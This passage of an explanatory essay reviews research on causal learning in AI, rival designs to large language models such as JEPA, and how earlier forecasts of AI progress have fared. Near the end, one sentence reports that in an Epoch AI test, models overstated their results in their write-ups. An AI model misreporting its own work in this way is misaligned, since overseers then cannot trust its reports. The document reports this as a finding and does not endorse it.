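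Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the model had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A model trained the ordinary way scored 17% on the test, and one trained with their method scored 67%.

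Invariant risk minimization did much less well on other data, and slightly worse than ordinary training on DomainBed's images. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explained part of this mathematically. When the relationships are linear, the method needs more training environments than there are misleading features. With fewer, a model that uses only misleading features can have a lower training error than the correct one. A photograph can have a great many misleading features, and developers rarely have more than a handful of environments.

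The result is worse when the relationships are not linear. A model can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and behave like the correct model on nearly all the training data, but still go back to the misleading features when test data looks different enough, which is the situation the method was meant to handle. If those features then predict the opposite of the correct answer, the model's accuracy is close to zero.

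In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed that the practical penalty can miss the right relationship even in very simple problems and do worse than ordinary training. The penalty is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. According to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), some of these failures remain even with infinitely many environments, because the simplified penalty accepts predictors that the original condition would rule out.

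### Do causes predict better?

Perhaps the idea was sound and only the algorithm was bad. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this by choosing the causes by hand. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they used published research to decide which features cause the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking among the causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease among the effects.

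In all 16 tasks, models trained on every available feature were more accurate than models trained only on the causes, in both familiar and new domains. The models with every feature also lost no more accuracy in new domains than the models with only the causes. Adding effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models trained on the selected causes.

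The restaurant example shows how this can happen. When σ² is 10, the causal model, which uses only bookings, has an average squared error of 10. The best model with both features, 0.091X₁ + 0.909X₂, has an error of 0.91. If the two-feature model is then used at a branch where staff count the plates less carefully, the variance of the noise in X₂ rises from 1 to v, and the model's error becomes 0.08 + 0.83v. This error reaches 10 when v is about 12, so the causal model is more accurate only if the variance of the counting noise grows more than about twelvefold.

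In theory, causes are the safest features to predict from when other features may change without limit, but most real shifts are milder. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory but do call into question whether its assumptions hold in practice. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that some of the features Nastl and Hardt selected as causes did not keep a stable relationship with the outcome, while some non-causal features did. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help developers much, because if they can identify the stable features, they can use them whether or not they are causes.

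### Two theorems about capable agents

Causal methods have a poor record, but a robust system may still have to acquire causal knowledge somehow. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that it must, under certain assumptions. If an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts, those decisions encode an approximate causal model of its environment, however the agent was trained.

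The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a review will be happy. It is told that, with probability q, the waiters will give everyone a dessert, and that otherwise a power cut will make every customer unhappy. The chance of a happy review is 0.86q, so the best agent switches from "unhappy" to "happy" when q passes 0.581. An observer who sees the switch can calculate that the chance of a happy review when everyone gets a dessert is 0.5/0.581 = 86%. If the waiters would instead give nobody a dessert, the switch comes at q = 0.641, so the chance of a happy review without dessert is 78%.

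The observer has now recovered the effect of the dessert from the agent's predictions alone. An agent that confused P(y|x) with P(y|do(x)) would have used 59% and 87%, and would have switched at 0.847 and 0.575. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, similar tests reveal the causal relations among all the variables that affect the outcome, including ones the agent can't observe. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model has errors of a similar size and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can use it to make near-optimal decisions after a shift.

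The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must know what has changed and do well after any change to any relevant variable. Its decision also can't affect the environment, which excludes most work by robots and coding agents, though Richens and Everitt expected to be able to lift this restriction. An agent that copes with every possible intervention has a causal model almost by definition, so the theorem is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. For an agent that handles only some shifts, the theorem implies only a partial model.

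Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for new goals instead of new environments. Here the agent's actions do change its surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of them and reach any one from any other, and the rules stay fixed. The agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine a model of what each action does, with an error of at most:

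√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that an action leads to a given result. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door half the time (P = 0.5) and δ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals with 101 steps, the error in its model is at most 0.075. With 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.0075. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. A generally competent agent's model can therefore contain almost no information about rare events. This is consistent with a self-driving car having an excellent average record and still driving into roadworks.

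An observer extracts the model by giving the agent a choice between two goals and noting which one it pursues. Richens and colleagues tried this in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The extracted model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

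An agent needs more causal knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. If two things always change together after an action, the agent can plan without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know which is the cause if something interferes with one of them, as can happen in a new environment.

Both sides of the dispute over built-in structure can cite these theorems. Richens and colleagues argue that if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers may as well build one in explicitly, which would make the agent easier to plan with and inspect. But the theorems hold for any architecture and training method, so a developer who relies on scale can answer that a large network trained on enough varied tasks will have to learn a world model by itself.

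Some evidence supports that answer. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which a small GPT model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. But the theorems don't guarantee that training will succeed. If several causal models fit the data equally well, as with the storks, a network of any size can't determine from the data which is right. The theorems are therefore a stronger argument for varied training data and the chance to act than for any particular design.

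### Testing language models

The first tests of language models gave very different results depending on whether a model could use what it had read. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used only measurements of the variables, whereas GPT-4 could rely on their names. GPT-4 also scored 92% on a set of counterfactual questions.

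*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, replaced meaningful variable names with letters so that models couldn't use them as clues. Its benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists which variables correlate and asks what follows about their causes. For example, if A and B are unrelated but both correlate with C, then A and B must both cause C, just as rain and a sprinkler both make grass wet. GPT-4 scored 29 on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed and false conclusions, compared with about 20 for random guessing. Fine-tuning raised one smaller model's score to 95, but that model did much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

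CLadder, another 2023 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three of Pearl's levels. Each question gives probabilities, as in the dessert example, from which the model must draw a conclusion. Some of the stories contradict common sense or use invented words, so a model can't rely on familiar facts. GPT-4 got 62% right, or 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps of a causal calculation.

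These scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do. Corr2Cause and CLadder questions have definite answers that follow from short deductions or calculations, and reinforcement learning has improved models most at this kind of work. A model that can prove open conjectures should be able to answer questions about three variables labelled with letters.

Newer benchmarks are closer to real research. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2026) tests models on statistical traps, such as the reversal in the dessert data, and finds serious weaknesses. *METER* (2026) compares models that reason at length, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with models that don't, using three levels of causal questions about a given text. *CausalDS* (2026) tests data-analysis agents, and *ACED-Bench* (2026) examines how agents gather causal evidence and act on it. This last ability matters most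 for a system that must handle new conditions, because its training data can't include every causal fact it will need.

### Are they only repeating what they read?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models can't be causal. The sentence "altitude affects temperature" is itself data, and a model can learn it like any other pattern in text. When the model later answers a causal question correctly, it may be repeating the fact without any internal model of mountains or air. The paper presents this as a conjecture, and its experiments suggested that the models of the time weren't very good even at repeating such facts.

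The objection is convincing for tests like the one with named variables, but weaker for questions whose answers nobody has written down. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn how to experiment just by studying experiments done by others, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

They trained an agent to imitate an expert who worked with systems of five variables, A to E. In each new system, the expert changed every variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training examples, D never affected E. The researchers then tested the agent on systems where D strongly affected E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. The expert's strategy explained the agent's choices better than simple rules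 did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the largest value.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar result with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Their prompt gave it four examples of experiments that tested whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the examples, the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could still identify the third feature when that was the answer in the test, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

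This result also answers part of Pearl's argument. A model that reads a scientific paper is learning passively, but the paper describes what happened when someone intervened. The internet is full of such reports, including accounts of programmers who changed a line of code and reran the program, so training text contains evidence about interventions as well as associations. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems had only a few variables and no feedback loops, and they expect better results from agents that also learn by acting.

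Leading models now get that practice. A coding agent intervenes when it edits a program and reruns the tests. The best models' near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games are stronger evidence, since a model can't recite rules it has to discover by experiment. "Causal parrot" therefore no longer describes the best models well when they can experiment.

AI systems may still have trouble learning cause and effect when they can't run experiments. In a game, an experiment takes one move and the rules never change. But researchers may need years and thousands of patients to find out whether a drug prevents heart failure, and nobody can rerun a country's history with a different interest rate. Without an experiment, a model has to rely on published claims and on records that leave out some confounders, and better reasoning can't supply the missing measurements.

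### Where causal methods are in use

Explicitly causal methods have little visible role in training leading models. The published recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, for example, rely on next-token prediction, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without a causal graph or invariance penalty. Causal evidence comes from the training data, which includes reports of experiments and the results of the model's own attempts. Developers could add more of this evidence with simulators, which can calculate the correct answer to any question about an intervention. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) takes this approach.

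In medicine and economics, by contrast, causal methods are routine. Drug regulators require randomised trials, epidemiologists adjust patient records for confounders, and economists look for policies that happened to affect people almost at random. Internet companies constantly run randomised tests on their users. Analysts can use free software such as Microsoft's DoWhy, which uses a causal graph and data to estimate the effect of an intervention. Analysts in these fields usually work with a few dozen named variables and an expert who can say which might affect which, so they avoid the hardest problem of causal representation learning.

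Drawing the graph takes expert time, and a language model could reduce it. Even if the model only repeats causal facts from its training text, that text contains far more of them than any one expert has read, so the model could propose likely causes and confounders for an analyst to check against data. The analyst would still have to watch for false claims that are common in the literature, since the model would repeat those too.

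## Could a different design replace the large language model?

Language models have spread from text into mathematics, games and robots, but several well-known researchers expect a different design to take over. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, to build one at a new company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI Labs' funding at $1.03 billion. Rich Sutton and David Silver want agents that learn mainly from their own actions, and Gary Marcus still wants neural networks joined to symbolic reasoning.

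### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

Nobody knows how to assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video. The 2021 Turing lecture left this problem open, and LeCun's design starts from it.

Suppose a video shows a car passing a tree with 1,000 leaves, and each leaf is equally likely to be light (1) or dark (0) in the next frame. The model's best guess for each leaf is 0.5, so it predicts a grey blur for the tree. The squared error is 0.25 per leaf whatever happens, or 250 for the tree. Learning where the car is going might lower the total error from 260 to 250, a small improvement because most of the error comes from leaves the model can't predict.

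LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An encoder network turns the video into lists of numbers called a representation, and a second network predicts the representation of the missing part. The encoder can omit details such as the leaves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules.

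Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-known version at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. It minimises:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with some patches removed. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ is the input that identifies the missing patches for the predictor. Ē is a second copy of the encoder, and sg means that training treats its output as a fixed target. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a missing patch and the target is (0.3, 0.5), the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

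The network can minimize this loss without learning anything. If the encoder gives (0, 0) for every video, the predictor can always be right. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the encoder uses only a few of the independent numbers available to it. A model that predicts words or pixels can't collapse this way, because its targets come from the data.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making Ē a slow-moving average of the encoder's recent parameters, so that training can't just move the target to wherever prediction is easiest. This usually works, but nobody fully understands why. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced such tricks with a penalty that pushes the representations towards a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A constant output is far from a bell curve, so it gets a large penalty. They also proved that, under certain conditions,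 this distribution gives the lowest expected error on later tasks that aren't known in advance. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the penalty doesn't produce that distribution in practice, and that the target is too strict. Their looser version reached the same accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

### What JEPA models can do

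A world model in LeCun's sense takes the present state and a possible action and predicts the next state. To turn V-JEPA 2 into one, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with data on the arm's movements. The user gives the robot a picture of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the goal. It then samples new movements around those and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the best movement, takes a new camera image, and plans again.

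The researchers tested this system in two laboratories that were absent from its training data, against Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Each figure covers 20 attempts:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
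| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With only twenty attempts, a 5-point gap could easily be luck, but the gap between 80% and 15% is too large for that. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

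The robot needed a lot of help, though. For pick-and-place tasks, people gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Long plans are hard because errors accumulate as each prediction builds on the last, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

Later models perform better or need much less computing power. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) doubled the model to 2 billion parameters and trained it to predict the visible patches as well as the missing ones, which improved grasping by 20%. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used the bell-curve penalty to train a model with only 15 million parameters in a few hours on one chip. The model planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained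 encoder. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but not significantly when an object changed colour, so it had learned something about how objects move. However, it planned only a few steps ahead and did worse than its rivals in the simplest of four simulated environments.

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) points out that these planners can fail even when collapse is avoided, because they choose actions by distance in the representation and nothing in the training makes those distances meaningful. In its tests, several standard methods mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the representation. A robot told to stand a cup up could then knock it over and calculate that it was close to its goal. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a representation stays varied overall but loses the information about the effects of actions.

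It is also unclear whether researchers have to give up predicting pixels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), at Apple, trained a network to predict pixels, froze it so that its representations couldn't collapse, and used those representations as the targets for a second network. A robot's world model succeeded 89% of the time with the second network as its encoder, compared with 66% with V-JEPA 2. Another group's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to generate Minecraft video and practised inside its own predictions. It then found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. However, the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that prediction, rather than reconstructing the picture, makes a video model's representations useful for choosing actions.

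### LeCun's answer to the success of language models

LeCun admits that predicting text worked much better than he expected. He says text is the easy case because it has a finite vocabulary and people have already done the abstracting. He also objects that a language model writes one token after another without searching for the best answer. He considers having it write many answers and choosing among them a very primitive kind of search. He also argues that developers can't train it on every question, so it will eventually be asked one that it answers stupidly.

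A 2024 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues supports him. They trained a transformer on directions for New York taxi rides until nearly all its routes were valid, then closed 1% of the streets. Only about two-thirds of its routes were then valid, and the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. But the model was small and trained only on directions. A current coding agent could write a route-finding program and rerun it whenever a street closed.

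The objection about search is weaker than it used to be. Reinforcement learning has taught language models to try an approach, check it and go back, and this primitive search in words has been enough to settle famous conjectures. LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world, where Playground reports that even the best language model still fails at most of the hardest robot tasks. Nobody has published a JEPA result on the same tasks, so these failures aren't yet evidence for his alternative. V-JEPA 2 also needed a language model to answer questions about video, which suggests that the two designs may become parts of one system.

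### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton argued that human data was running out as a source of progress. An agent that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. It also learns their mistakes. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have attributed the weather to spirits.

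"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn continuously from one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years. Their rewards would come from the world instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. A rater who only reads a cake recipe has to guess how good the cake will be, so a better reward would come from someone who has eaten it. A health agent could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a second network could learn which of these measurements matter to that user. The paper's main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

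Much of this has since happened with language models, which are now trained on tasks with checkable results and spend hours acting in software. Learning that continues during use remains distinctive, as does Sutton's more radical view that imitating people is the wrong starting point. AlphaZero is the best precedent for his view, since it surpassed programs that had learned from human games.

An agent that starts from nothing learns slowly because each reward carries little information. A health agent that gets one sleep score a night has only 365 after a year, whereas AlphaZero could play millions of games because a simulated game takes seconds. An agent could learn faster by predicting everything it observes as well as its rewards, which brings the programme close to LeCun's. Or it could start from a pretrained language model, as companies do. The era of experience therefore looks more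 like a next stage for language models than a replacement, unless someone shows that pretraining on human text holds an agent back later.

### Do machine-checked proofs vindicate the symbolic camp?

*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) lists neural-symbolic AI first among six possible successors to today's methods. The approach is attractive because it could combine explicit rules, which give reliable, step-by-step conclusions, with neural networks, which learn from data and handle noise. The two are hard to combine because a network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights, while a logic program requires distinct symbols.

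DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a language model with a symbolic program. The program deduces everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. When it gets stuck, the language model adds something to the diagram. If the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. The program can then show that the two halves have equal sides and therefore equal angles. On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 alone and 25 with the model's additions.

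A language model that writes proofs in Lean also combines neural and symbolic methods, but more loosely. The network generates a proof, and a program built on formal logic accepts or rejects it. Marcus has cited such systems as support for his view, and in 2025 he argued that o3's use of a Python interpreter had vindicated neural-symbolic AI. Jensen and colleagues also count language models that call symbolic tools among the field's current efforts.

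By that definition the hybrid is already the dominant design, but it differs greatly from what Marcus proposed in 2020, which was for people to supply a large store of explicit knowledge and the machinery to reason with it. In today's systems the network holds the knowledge and selects every step, and the symbolic part is ordinary software that already existed. A symbolic checker isn't always necessary. AlphaProof needed Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year later models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold standard by writing proofs in plain English. Symbolic checking matters far more for research-level proofs that are too long for people to check with confidence. Marcus was right that reliable reasoning benefits from symbols, but his prediction that networks would stall unless researchers built symbols into them has so far been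 wrong.

### Changes inside the language model

While these arguments went on, developers replaced many parts of the language model. Most of the changes make the model more efficient without changing what it learns to do.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation of an ordinary network of the same size. It still needs enough memory to hold all 671 billion parameters.

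Other designs change or replace attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. If it instead compares each token with at most 2,048 selected earlier ones, as a DeepSeek model from September 2025 does, the second figure falls to about 2 billion, plus a scan that takes little computation to select them. Designs such as Mamba (2023) go further and compress everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. These designs can lose details that turn out to matter, so developers often mix them with ordinary attention layers.

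Diffusion text models start with a row of blanks and fill in many at a time over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. This can be much faster, but words chosen at the same time may not fit together. If "Brussels sprouts" and "green beans" are equally likely, a model that fills both blanks independently will write "Brussels beans" or "green sprouts" half the time. More passes reduce this problem but slow the model down somewhat.

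Diffusion models may also learn more from limited text. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that repeated text stayed nearly as useful as new text for up to about 100 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with about four for autoregressive models. Each pass hides different words, so the same sentence gives the model something new to predict. Diffusion models need more computation to gain this advantage, so they would suit a future in which chips are plentiful and text is scarce. They would still be large networks that learn by predicting missing words.

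### Back to research, or nearly finished?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He complained mainly that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats one who practises for 100, but whom nobody would expect to have the better career.

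Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, had taken the opposite view earlier that year. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he predicted that someone looking back from 2035 would find only three fundamental ideas: transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, with steadily more use of images and other data. He expected the remaining work to be refinement, though still hard. Pachocki also sees no need to change the overall approach, but DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary.

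These views are closer than they sound. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, so the companies that scaled the most were also doing a great deal of research. The two sides disagree about whether the next important idea will fit within the present design. In their public accounts of 2026, the companies attribute their gains to McGrew's three ingredients, which supports his view so far. He was less right about pretraining. He said it had reached diminishing returns, but OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply a year later. Sutskever's complaint is harder to test, because a model can score well on almost any benchmark with more practice, like the student in his example.

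### Is the field still looking for alternatives?

A successor can only appear if someone is working on it. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and concluded that each breakthrough narrows the range of ideas from which the next could come.

Researchers picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread across the keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it. It stayed near 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 2025. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years. Researchers switched subfields 919,000 times during the whole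 period, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

Lu and colleagues tracked ideas over time by counting nouns. They treated a noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years below that threshold. The number of new ideas surged after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, then declined. The number of active ideas fell further below its fitted ceiling the second time. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

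Nouns are a poor measure of ideas, because "attention" was an ordinary word long before 2017 and a fashionable new term can rename an old method. The study also can't separate the transformer's influence from that of the money that came with it, and it misses unpublished work inside companies. Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion. A smaller share of papers also doesn't necessarily mean less work on alternatives. If alternatives fall from 10% of 10,000 papers to 5% of 40,000, the number of papers about them doubles.

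*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) used a different measure, comparing the vocabulary of pairs of papers, and found that computer science had been narrowing almost steadily since well before language models, and slightly more slowly since 2021. It found no change in physics or mathematics. Both studies find that computer science has narrowed, but they differ on whether the transformer started it. Neither shows that narrowing delays breakthroughs. Only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks in the decades before 2012, so a small community can be enough to produce a breakthrough.

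### How a rival could overtake

A new design has to compete with language models that keep improving. If their training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival that is ten times as efficient today loses its lead in about 15 months unless it improves too. A rival with a steeper scaling law would do better, but its advantage may not show up in small experiments. Suppose a language model's reducible loss falls 30% with every tenfold increase in compute, while a rival's starts twice as high at 10²⁰ FLOP and falls 40%. The rival does worse until compute reaches about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then does better. A university could never afford a run that large, and a company that looked only at small runs would drop the idea.

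The transformer got past this obstacle because it was already better at translation at a modest scale and it suited the chips that companies owned. A successor might first take hold where language models are weak, such as in robotics, and spread from there. The large companies could also adopt it within months, as they did with reasoning, in which case the leading developers would stay the same. A gradual replacement might be hard to recognise. If a language model calls a JEPA planner whenever it has to move a robot arm, the amount of training compute developers devote to each design is probably the best guide to which matters more.

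The clearest sign that another design had overtaken the large language model would be equal capability with much less compute. A convincing comparison would need models of several sizes, the same data, and a language model tuned just as carefully as its rival, since new methods often beat weak baselines. The advantage would also have to hold or grow as the models got larger.

The other convincing result would be a useful task that a rival design can learn and language models can't, even after developers train them for it. Such claims about language models have often proved wrong, as their rapid progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. A harder task would be for a robot to learn to work in an unfamiliar home's kitchen in an afternoon and still be improving a year later. If a JEPA or experience-trained robot could do that while language models with the same practice and a larger budget kept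 failing, LeCun or Sutton would have evidence for their approach that more scaling couldn't easily overturn.

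## How have earlier predictions fared, and what do researchers expect now?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers argued about what would drive AI progress, and enough has happened since to judge their predictions. A forecaster can be right that a problem will be solved but wrong about the method, so it helps to judge predictions about outcomes and methods separately.

### The three challenges of the Turing lecture

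Bengio and colleagues named three weaknesses that they thought scaling alone wouldn't fix. The first was that machines needed too many labelled examples and too many trials. Self-supervised learning, the remedy they proposed, has largely solved the labelling problem, at least for text. Sorting reviews took thousands of labelled examples in 2018 and now takes a handful in a prompt.

But machines still need far more experience than people do. Open-weight models train on 20 to 40 trillion tokens, while a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training models on child-sized amounts of text. Another example from the lecture is that people learn to drive in a few hours. Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026 and still had trouble at road closures.

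Distribution shift was the next weakness. As an example of what people do well, the lecture gave driving in a city with unusual traffic rules, and Waymo's cars failed at something similar on the freeway. Software agents have done much better, and the best ones now learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester. The lecture suggested training networks to discover causes from interventions, and giving them "fast weights", a second set of connections that change quickly and serve as short-term memory. Attention over a long prompt now provides much of the short-term memory that fast weights were meant to provide. Causal training methods have rarely beaten ordinary training, and most of the improvement came from more varied data, larger models and reinforcement learning.

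Deliberate, step-by-step reasoning has improved most, from "in its infancy" in 2021 to proofs of famous conjectures in 2026. Bengio and his co-authors hoped to achieve this with new network designs inspired by neuroscience. Companies instead used the ordinary transformer, had it write out its reasoning and rewarded correct answers. The lecture's suggestion that an intuitive network could guide a search, as in AlphaGo, was closer to what happened. The lecture was also right that networks could learn to do the work of symbolic AI without hand-written rules.

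Taken literally, the claim about "scaling alone" has held up, since reinforcement learning was added to scaled-up pretraining. But this was a smaller change than the lecture implied, and reinforcement learning also works better with more compute.

### Marcus and the 20-year roadmap

Marcus's 2020 claims have proved less accurate. He expected that systems without explicit symbols and stored causal knowledge would always resemble GPT-2, but GPT-4 had made that view untenable by 2023. Its developers improved on GPT-2 mainly through more pretraining, without having to write out a store of common-sense facts.

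Marcus has misjudged the pace since then as well. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the mathematical advances of 2026, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Marcus's objection that success at closed-ended tasks is little evidence of success at open-ended ones has held up better. Models have improved most where software can check the answer, and they remain weak at tasks like designing a useful evaluation.

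*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), led by Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, runs until 2039. One of its goals was systems that combine many skills, which researchers were expected to build from separate modules and shared stores of machine-readable knowledge. Such systems now exist, but developers made them mostly by training one network on a very wide range of data. Another goal was for people to work with machines through speech and pictures, which chatbots now allow.

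Another of its goals was "self-aware learning", which included learning from a few examples or an instruction. In-context learning provides this. The goal also included assessing how reliable one's conclusions are, which AI systems have done poorly. In Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method, both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

The roadmap called for a national computing infrastructure that university researchers could share, but companies built the largest machines. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to organise the roadmap, later published its next big study of the field, AAAI (2025). By then, more and more researchers were working in companies, where the hardware was easier to get.

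### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI used a more cautious method in its 2025 report. It looked for benchmarks on which scores were already rising and asked what models would be able to do if the rise continued. It expected that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, answer open-ended questions about biology protocols, and help mathematicians formalise proof sketches, turning them into a form that a computer can check line by line.

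The prediction about formalising came true about four years early, and AI did far more than help with a sketch. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that agents directed by its staff took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

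Epoch AI presented its forecasts as a minimum, so faster progress doesn't prove them wrong. The bigger surprise came on a task it hadn't tried to date, "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem", which it gave as an example of something at which models hardly improved with scale. About a year later, an internal Anthropic model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. When every model scores zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend and can't tell whether the first success is one year away or twenty.

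Epoch AI also expected the physical side of science to advance more slowly than the digital side. For example, drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, whatever AI contributes in the meantime. Nothing in 2026 has contradicted this forecast.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

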